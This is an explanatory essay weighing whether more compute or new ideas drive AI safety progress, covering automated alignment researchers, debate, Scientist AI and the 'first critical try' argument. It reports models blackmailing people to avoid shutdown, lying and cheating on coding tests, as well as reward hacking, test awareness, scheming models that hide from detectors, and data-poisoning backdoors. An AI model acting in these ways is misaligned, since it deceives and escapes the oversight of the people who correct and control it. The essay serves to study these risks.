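# Can more compute buy progress in AI safety research, or does it need new ideas?

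## What the question asks

AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. A system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do, and this can increase greatly without the system becoming better aligned.

Over the past decade, AI models became more capable largely because developers trained them with more compute (computing power, measured in chip time or arithmetic operations). Some researchers think more compute can produce similar progress in safety, some think the hard problems need new ideas, and others think the main obstacle is checking whether a proposed solution works.

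### How developers make and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes training in stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from an immense collection of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human preferences or, in areas like mathematics and coding, from an automatic check of the answer. Much of the training for alignment happens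 at this stage.

Running a trained model also takes compute. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the compute they use while answering is called inference-time compute. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and software that lets it work towards a goal over many steps.

Developers usually test capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks exist for alignment too, but developers also rely on automated auditing, which Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, described in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). An auditing agent puts the model under test into a scenario, such as imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike considered this the best available measure of alignment, but still very imperfect. AI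 systems often do better in tests of any kind than in real use, and a model may also behave differently when it detects that its alignment is being tested. Anthropic found that one training dataset had caused much of this test awareness in its model Claude Opus 4.5, and removed the dataset.

### Three things compute can buy

People who say that more compute can improve AI safety may mean that it lets human researchers run more experiments, makes one particular model behave more safely, or provides research labour from AI agents. Evidence for one of these claims does little to establish the others.

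Work on data poisoning shows what compute can do for human researchers. A poisoner slips documents into the training data to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in its data. Attacks with 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models' training data, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016%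 of the total.

It is hard to see how anyone could have established this without training the models. Training from scratch was expensive enough that the researchers resumed training from existing public models for their follow-up tests. So compute clearly produced knowledge, but that knowledge was about attacks and did not make any model safer. The paper's summary ends with a call for more research on defences.

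Using compute to make a single model safer is different from using it to advance safety research. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses the term "alignment burden" for the data, compute or lost capability needed to bring a model of a given size to a fixed safety target. In a pilot on Qwen2.5, a family of open models of up to 72 billion parameters, Canale planted a backdoor and then tried to train it away. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed at four of the five model sizes. Training compute was therefore much less effective when the trigger was unknown, and finding the trigger is a research problem.

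Developers can also spend compute on a model's behaviour by letting it reason for longer. This helps a lot in mathematics and coding, but in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) did not find a similar benefit for safety in four open-weight reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first step of its reasoning, before any visible deliberation. The classifier predicted with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% whether the model would eventually refuse or comply, where guessing would give 50%. Switching the reasoning on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones; gains in one came with losses in the other. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems,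 but it counts against treating longer reasoning as a general remedy.

Research labour from AI agents is the newest of the three things compute can buy. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments, analysed the results and shared them on a common forum. They studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker "teacher" model. The teacher stands in for humans who must one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on the correct answers.

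Two human researchers spent seven days working on existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the agents had reached a near-perfect 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic then tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model in commercial use, and saw no statistically significant improvement. The company thought this might be because the trial was an early one that tested a single idea with a simple scoring method.

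In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). Each method the agents proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further trial, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that within 60 hours they had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 it released.

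So AI labour can make a frontier-scale model safer, at least against failures that researchers know how to measure. Anthropic acknowledged that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. It also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### New ideas and more trials

A conceptual breakthrough here means a new idea that changes how a problem is stated or solved. In incremental empirical work, researchers run more trials of known methods, varying the data, the training objective or the settings, and keep what scores better. The agents' work on sycophancy was incremental. Of the methods they proposed, 98% used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents found a way to produce cleaner examples, which was a useful improvement to the technique but did not change how the problem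 is stated.

Weak-to-strong supervision is a better example of a new idea. The worry about supervising systems smarter than people was largely theoretical until 2023, when Collin Burns and colleagues proposed having a weak model supervise a strong one, in place of a human, and measuring how much of the strong model's ability survives. This turned the worry into an experiment that a small team could run. The nine copies of Claude worked entirely inside that framework, so they did not have to invent the problem or the score.

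People sometimes confuse this distinction with another, about how to tell whether research is good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws that second distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). For what Carlsmith calls number-go-up work, people mainly check whether a metric improved. For normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is right. For conceptual research, they have no experiments or proofs to rely on and must think the matter through, as in philosophy or futurism.

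A breakthrough does not have to be conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Special relativity changed how physicists understood light, but experiments could test it. A philosophical argument can also be hard to check even if it contains no new ideas. A lack of new ideas is therefore a different problem from a lack of ways to verify them, and the two need different remedies.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

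In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, discuss checking at the level of single tasks. They place research tasks on a spectrum.

Tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have a clear test of success on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks have no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People would struggle to write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they recognise buses without trouble, so they can train a model to do the same.

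Hard-to-supervise tasks are the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Suppose researchers deliberately build a small misaligned model, experiment on it, and must then decide whether the result implies that a much stronger system is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. If researchers share a mistaken picture of how such systems work, consulting more of them will not correct the answer. Training an AI agent on their approval would make matters worse, since the agent would learn to produce answers they find convincing.

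On this account, alignment contains many such tasks because researchers cannot measure its target directly. Capability researchers train a model, measure it on a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot safely put a powerful system where it could do serious damage and wait to see what it does. They use proxies instead, such as honesty tests and readings of a model's internal state, and have to judge how much they can learn from them.

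The categories are not fixed, though. PGR made part of the supervision problem measurable, and automated auditing did something similar for the behaviour of production models. Compute is much easier to use on a task with a trustworthy score, because agents can try a hundred methods and keep the best. People in the field disagree about how much of alignment will ever have such a score. Leike listed several areas that researchers had made measurable, but also reported that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite devoting much of its 2025 work on scalable oversight to them. Scalable oversight refers to the methods by which people or weaker models supervise more capable systems.

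### A question about timing

The important question is whether researchers can solve alignment, through more compute or new ideas, for each level of capability before systems at that level arrive. Without that time limit, the question is not very useful, because researchers might well solve alignment by either route if they had centuries.

Let c(t) be the capability of the strongest system in use at time t, including use inside the company that built it, and let s(t) be the highest capability for which working safety methods exist. The requirement is that s(t) ≥ c(t) at every time t, not just eventually. Compute can raise both quantities, so showing that it helps safety research does not show that safety keeps pace with capability.

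*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026), a forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the point with two hypothetical scenarios. In World 1, AI makes capability research ten times faster in 2030, but alignment research speeds up only in 2032 because it needs new conceptual insights and has weak feedback. In World 2, AI helps solve key safety problems in 2030, but capability research doesn't benefit from AI labour until 2032 because it depends mostly on larger computing clusters. AI helps safety research in both worlds, but in World 1 it does so only after much more capable systems have arrived.

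The condition has to hold at each level because methods that work at one level may stop working at the next. In January 2026 Leike described current alignment work as being on "easy mode", since people could still read and understand what the models produced. He accordingly proposed the modest target of building an AI researcher that is as good as human researchers at alignment and that they have reason to trust. It can then help with the next step, so they need not align a vastly superhuman system themselves. Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain in which Agent N helps assess whether Agent N+1 is safe, and Agent N+1, once in use, helps assess Agent N+2. One wrong assessment can put a misaligned system to work on all later assessments.

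There are three main positions on what is most likely to break this chain or hold it together. The compute position is that more computing power, used for experiments, safer training and AI researchers, will provide most of what each new level requires. The ideas position is that the central problems need conceptual breakthroughs, which more trials of known methods will not produce. The checking position is that the scarcest things are the ability to tell whether safety results are correct and institutions able to act on the answer.

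## The case that more compute can buy safety

Some people who expect compute to provide most of what safety needs want safety methods that get better the more compute a developer puts into them. Others want to spend the compute on AI systems that do the research and find the methods. Both groups draw on the history of AI, in which researchers who relied on more computation have usually got better results than those who didn't.

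### The bitter lesson

The best-known account of that history is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation work best in the end, and by a large margin. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation does best by building human knowledge into the program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and by then the built-in knowledge tends to get in the way.

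The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later replaced hand-designed features with neural networks. Sutton identified search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation is added.

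Sutton's claim is about which ideas last, so it doesn't imply that a field can do without ideas. Learning from self-play was itself an idea. His examples also come from fields with a clear score. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech recogniser gets the word right or wrong. How far the lesson applies to safety depends partly on how much of safety work can be scored this way.

### Methods that improve with compute

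In *The Sweet Lesson*, Hoogland (2025) drew the corollary that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute. This is a requirement for a good solution, not a prediction that scaling alone would solve the problem. He listed six lines of research that try to meet it. In one of them, AI control, a red team tries to get sabotage past a blue team's safeguards. The longer they play, the better the estimate of how often a scheming model would succeed. Two others, debate and Scientist AI, show in more detail where the compute goes and what it is supposed to achieve.

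*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and each agent tries only to win. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth.

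Suppose the question is how many primes are below some enormous number. Alice gives a total for the whole range and another for its lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points out which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Each round halves the range, so a range of a million numbers takes about 20 rounds. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number for primality, without counting the primes.

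Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, generalizes this. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If one agent offers an answer x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", which covers more problems. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition. With polynomially many statements, debate covers the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. So a longer debate between stronger agents lets the same judge settle harder questions.

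Human attention is the scarce resource in this arrangement, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of it a debate needs. For every problem in a class slightly broader than PSPACE, the number of pieces of the material the judge has to check grows only with the logarithm of the material's length. About 20 checks are enough for an input of a million bits. Developers could therefore spend far more compute on the debaters while hardly adding to the judge's work.

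Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as analogies. The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who applies H without error, but human judges make mistakes. Their one experiment was also small. Two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as the judge, and with six pixels its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), proposes a different use of compute, a system called Scientist AI that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data and weighs them by Bayes' rule, so a theory's probability is proportional to its prior plausibility multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. Its inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories. A developer could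 use the system as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action if the estimated probability that it would cause harm exceeds some threshold.

There are far too many possibilities to average over exactly, so a neural network has to approximate the answer, and more compute improves the approximation. A network that learns by imitating human text is eventually limited by the supply of text, but the inference machine would train on examples generated by the world model, so the developer could have as many as it could pay for. Bengio and colleagues compared this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network, which can train on an endless supply of games against itself. The training objective has a unique best solution, the correct probability, and the network should come closer to it as compute grows. They contrasted this with training an agent to maximise reward,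 where more compute may allow the agent to discover that it can tamper with the reward.

### The limit has to be safe

Hoogland says the corollary holds only if a method's ideal limit is safe. That limit is the result the method would reach with unlimited resources, and extra compute moves the method closer to it. A comment under the essay gives an example where the limit isn't safe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model is trained to get high scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. If training goes on long enough, the predicted rating keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. A larger reward model reduces this divergence, so the same compute can help or do harm, depending on which network it is used for.

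Hoogland divides the work between theorists and experimenters, an idea taken from a talk by Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the debate paper. Theorists work out where a method ends up given enough compute and data. Experimenters check whether real training meets the theory's conditions, such as whether learning has converged. This version of the case for compute therefore depends on theoretical work that compute doesn't replace.

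That work is unfinished for debate. A dishonest agent may be able to make a false claim whose flaw takes too much computation for the honest agent to find. For instance, it could claim that a huge number is prime, and an opponent who wants to refute this directly would have to find a divisor. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a form of debate designed to deal with such arguments. Its strict standard for success is that the agent must answer almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Theorists are still studying the game, and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) attempts to analyse how superintelligent agents would play it.

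*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) explains what more compute can do for Scientist AI. It brings the network's estimate closer to the exact Bayesian answer, given the data and the starting assumptions. But that answer can be wrong if the data are too thin, the starting assumptions are bad, or the true theory is not among those the system can consider. Training the network further does not correct these errors. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the system, describes the safety argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The argument covers the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but not the safety of agents built on top of it.

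### Barak's version

Debate and Scientist AI are designs for future systems, but Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, bases his argument on models that companies already sell. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak wrote that models had become more aligned by several measures as they became more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes. They were still vulnerable to adversarial inputs, sometimes dishonest, and prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

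Barak thinks researchers need ways to turn compute into better intent-following, honesty and monitoring, and into alignment for large groups of agents. He expects this to take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea. His main evidence is that alignment has kept improving even though he thinks models have arguably passed the point where human supervision can reliably ensure safety. He attributes this improvement to the near absence of scheming and collusion, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. His optimism depends on that continuing, because if models started to scheme, he wrote, developers would find it hard even to measure their alignment.

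How much safety each unit of compute adds also matters. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), Barak compared alignment to cryptography, where an attacker's chance of success falls exponentially as the key gets longer, so defenders can get nearly any level of security with modest extra computation. He called this extremely lucky, and wrote that nobody yet knows how the reliability of alignment depends on the compute used to train or run a model.

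The compute needed to reach a given level of safety depends heavily on how quickly failures fall as compute grows. Suppose a developer wants to go from one failure in 100 tasks to one in 10 million. If each extra unit of compute cuts failures tenfold, the developer must go from two units to seven, or 3.5 times as much. If failures are inversely proportional to compute, the developer needs 100,000 times as much. Commercial aviation has reached a comparable failure rate, with about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) points out that this took decades.

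### Buying researchers

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out the automation argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that people need only build a minimal viable product, not solve all of alignment. This product would be an AI system that is aligned enough to be trusted with alignment research and can make more progress on it than they can. Alignment research was short of talented people at the time, and a company can't produce them at will. But once AI does most of the research, the company can move chips from capability work to alignment work whenever its alignment methods fall short.

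This plan works only if people can judge research they did not do. Leike argued that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, and offered the machine learning conference NeurIPS as evidence. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conference rejects most papers, so two committees choosing at random at the same rates would also agree more than half the time. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee is right. Leike made an exception for work designed to deceive. An AI system that secretly controlled the random numbers used in training could plant a backdoor, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it.

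OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it created a team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured. According to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work and align superintelligence step by step. To align the first such researcher, the team would use AI to help people evaluate AI, and automate the search for bad behaviour and for worrying structures inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

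OpenAI opened its Superalignment announcement by saying that it needed scientific and technical breakthroughs. So the team accepted that new ideas were necessary, and it expected compute to produce them.

In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Daniel Filan that the appeal of automating research is that AI researchers scale much better than human ones, because a company that wants more of them can buy more chips. He wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. The work left to people limits how much output can grow. If people still do 1% of the original work for each result, output can rise at most about a hundredfold, or a thousandfold if they do 0.1%, however many AI researchers the company runs.

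### Leike's argument in 2026

By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and could point to results. In *Alignment is not solved* he first described an earlier worry. Companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and some researchers had warned that this would produce models that pursue their own goals and deceive people about it. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 seemed to confirm this. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most models of that generation would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says did not age well.

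It became outdated because simple interventions worked. To stop models from doing things like blackmail when they act as agents, Anthropic made examples of good behaviour, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for reward models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests, and it had stayed there as of Leike's essay.

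In Anthropic's automated audits, Sonnet 4.5 also scored as much better aligned than the two Claude models of May 2025, and Opus 4.5, released in November, scored better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Anthropic estimated that its own models' awareness of being tested explained little of their progress. Leike said he could not speak for other companies' models.

This is good evidence that developers can remove a fault once they notice it and can reproduce it. It is weaker evidence that they can remove faults a model hides. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reported in January 2026 that audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. Catching a covert saboteur would be a harder test, and more relevant if companies are going to hand their alignment research to AI.

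Leike argued that his modest target, a trusted AI researcher of human ability, would be enough, because if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could an AI researcher of the same ability. Claude was already writing almost all of the team's research code, running standard experiments and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike expected the rest of the transition to come in small steps, which would let Anthropic adjust its safeguards as it went.

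Others also rely heavily on developers being able to work step by step. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He does not expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need so much capital and progress has been so smooth.

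That leaves research taste, the sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing. Leike accepted that taste might be hard to automate, but suggested that AI researchers could make up for it by trying many things that a person with better taste would skip, filtering the findings, and replicating the most interesting ones many times. If that failed, people could keep making the decisions that need taste, which took up only a very small part of his team's time.

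### Which premises carry the argument

All of Leike's evidence came from alignment on "easy mode". Once people could no longer understand what models were doing, he wrote, alignment research would feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Transformer reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research held the same view. So the successes of 2025 support the claim that developers can align an AI researcher of roughly human level. The argument that stronger systems can be aligned depends on how good that researcher's work is.

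AI agents should do good research wherever their work can be scored reliably. In one of Anthropic's trials, they closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Leike's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks and did not really know why. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve. Leike did not think this ruled out automating alignment research. Where that research has no metric, he proposed writing a marking scheme, letting AI agents optimise against it and tightening it until it became hard to cheat.

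A small trial in July 2026 suggests that engineering and compute don't easily make up for a lack of research taste. Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, according to MINT's research newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The original researchers gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

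Two cases can't settle the matter, and Leike had in mind far more attempts than this. But somebody still has to recognise the good result among the many poor ones, so running more experiments shifts the need for taste from choosing experiments to judging findings. That makes it less reassuring that taste takes up little of a researcher's time today. If it takes 5% of the work, people who do that part themselves can raise output at most twentyfold, and they would have far more findings to judge than now.

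Replication has a similar weakness, which a commenter on *Alignment is not solved* pointed out. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same mistake. Three independent checks that each miss a particular flaw 10% of the time will all miss it only once in 1,000 times, but three checks with the same blind spot can all miss it as often as one does. The commenter added that small judgements, such as what to plot, run through all research, so they are hard to isolate and check. The case for automation is therefore strongest where errors show up in a measurement, and much weaker where finding them takes the same judgement that produced them.

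Barak agrees that AI should help with safety research, but he rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough for AI systems to take over the research from here. He gave two reasons in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. First, he argued that there will be no pause between the arrival of expert AI researchers and the widespread use of powerful agents, so these AI researchers will come too late to solve the problem beforehand. Second, he expects safety to come from many layers of protection, some of which developers must build now if they want to use later discoveries. For example, cryptographers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996, but many systems still used it in 2020.

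A person can therefore support using compute to improve alignment and still refuse to leave the problem to automated researchers. The two views lead to different budgets. Under Leike's 2022 plan, a company can shift compute to alignment when its methods prove inadequate, while Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times.

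## The case that new ideas must come first

Leike and Barak disagree about budgets, but both expect safety to improve mainly through repeated work on the kinds of models that companies already build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks researchers lack the necessary knowledge. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work. He wrote that people with that book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

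His example of such an idea comes from ordinary machine learning. Each unit in a neural network passes its input through a simple function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), whose slope is never more than 1/4. Training sends a correction backwards through the layers and multiplies it by a slope at each one. After ten layers, the slopes alone shrink the correction to less than a millionth of its size. The ReLU, max(x, 0), has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so multiplying by it doesn't shrink the correction. The ReLU is simpler than the sigmoid, yet the field took decades to adopt it.

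The example also supports the case for compute, because researchers could confirm that the ReLU worked by training networks with it. Yudkowsky worries that alignment researchers won't be able to run such trials where they matter most.

The case for new ideas rests on three independent arguments. Methods tuned on weak models may fail on systems strong enough to defeat their developers, who would then have no second chance. Researchers who have no theory of what they are measuring may improve only a proxy. And some research may have to happen in a fixed order, in which case extra workers or chips wouldn't speed it up.

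### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were right. But they can't learn from a failure that kills them, so they have to train systems at a safe level of capability and hope that the results carry over to a dangerous one.

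He gave two main reasons to doubt that they will. The first is that some problems appear late. A system has to be quite capable before it can deceive its developers by deliberately behaving well. If deception appears at a typical point, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will appear only after deception does. Researchers can try to produce these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one, produce it in the right form, and find a solution that still works on the real problem.

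The second reason is that abilities may carry over to new situations better than goals do. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training tasks but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. Yudkowsky compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people did not value that outcome for itself and later invented contraception. This is a single case, and he acknowledged that some readers would deny that it applies to training neural networks.

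Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the future into Before, when AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. A commenter quoted much of the book's online supplement under Barak's *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The supplement compares the problem to letting a co-worker, Bob, play dictator of a small town to test whether he would make a safe dictator. Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

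Developers could try to make an AI believe that it has a real opportunity to take over. But to know whether its state of mind in the test matches the one it would have in the real situation, they would need a theory of how such minds work and how they change as they become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they can't reproduce, as with some space probes, but those engineers had strong predictive theories.

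To reject this argument, a critic has to believe, as Barak does, that systems too weak to win will fail in ways that teach developers what they need to know about systems that could win. He expects a long series of Bobs, who start as interns and gradually get more responsibility. The argument requires all of them to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thinks it much more likely that their failures will get bigger along the way. Many copies of models from several companies will be running, so some will probably get caught even if each calculates carefully when to act.

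*Continuity Assumptions* (2022) argues that if capability grows continuously, researchers will be able to study intermediate systems, including some that try to deceive people and are bad at it. Another commenter on Barak's essay noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions is not by itself a reason to expect failure.

Defenders of the argument reply that gradual progress doesn't remove the threshold. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when the estimate passes some level that its developers don't know. It will behave well until that day and then act, even though its capability never jumped. One commenter described a harder version, in which schemers above capability X can reliably avoid detection, but a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers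 can then study only schemers below X, which differ from the dangerous ones because they are bad at hiding.

One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming also disagreed with him. He or she expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models became more aware of their situation and received more safety training, which would look like progress. That makes some of Leike's evidence hard to interpret, because both sides would have predicted the drop in blackmail that Anthropic measured in 2025. A better test would be whether researchers can reliably catch models that are trying to hide something, and whether they still can as the models improve.

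Though optimistic, Barak wrote that current alignment methods will not scale, that researchers need new ones, and that he doesn't expect success by default. He also thought people might see a series of growing failures and explain them away. So he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether there will be warnings. According to a December 2025 review in Lawfare, the book left that question open, along with how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

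Even good warnings may not be enough if each new generation of systems tests the methods again. One commenter compared this to a repeated game that people can lose only once. If each generation carried an independent 1% risk of an unrecoverable failure, the chance of getting through 50 generations would be about 60%. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects to having AI solve alignment because the difficulty of the problem is unknown, nobody has tried the method before, and failure would be fatal. If alignment turned out to be easy, the last two concerns would remain.

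### Measuring without a theory

The argument from missing theory would apply even if we could recover from every failure. Training adjusts a model according to its outputs, and *AGI Ruin* argues that no one has a general way to give a model a particular inner property or verify that it has one. A model may give good answers because it is honest or because it has learned what its judges like, and a score based on those answers is the same either way.

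More compute could make this worse, because a model that learns people's ratings more exactly also learns their mistakes. Yudkowsky saw a similar problem with tools that read a model's internal state. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, the training partly improves the model's thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. The developers can't tell from the detector how much of each has happened.

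In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews conducted in 2023 and early 2024 with safety researchers, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that changing the training process might greatly affect how likely it is to produce a deceptive model. But he said researchers had very little ability to tell whether a given change made deception more or less likely, and that without this ability, tinkering doesn't help much. He thought they would need to understand the model's internal workings.

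In the discussion of Barak's essay, a member of the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, argued that alignment tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others. If developers keep whatever scores well, models will appear more aligned with each generation, while the kinds of misalignment that nobody can test for may get worse.

Soares argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that the bitter lesson is partly responsible for this, because developers have learned that the fastest way to build a more powerful system sheds little light on how it works. He considered the prospects for aligning systems smarter than people quite dim without a "science of artificial minds", but he also expected such a science to make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. This is a problem for the argument for putting new ideas first, because it means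 that new ideas, like compute, can raise capability faster than safety.

A critic of the argument has to argue that today's measures track the real target closely enough, or that experiments will show where they don't. Some evidence supports the critic. In the same interviews, Alex Turner said that language models usually do what people mean, even when a request is short and omits most of the details. He took this as a reason to drop older scenarios in which an AI follows its instructions literally, with disastrous results. Still, a model can understand a request without wanting to fulfil it, and only its understanding is easy to see in an answer.

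### Nine thousand papers

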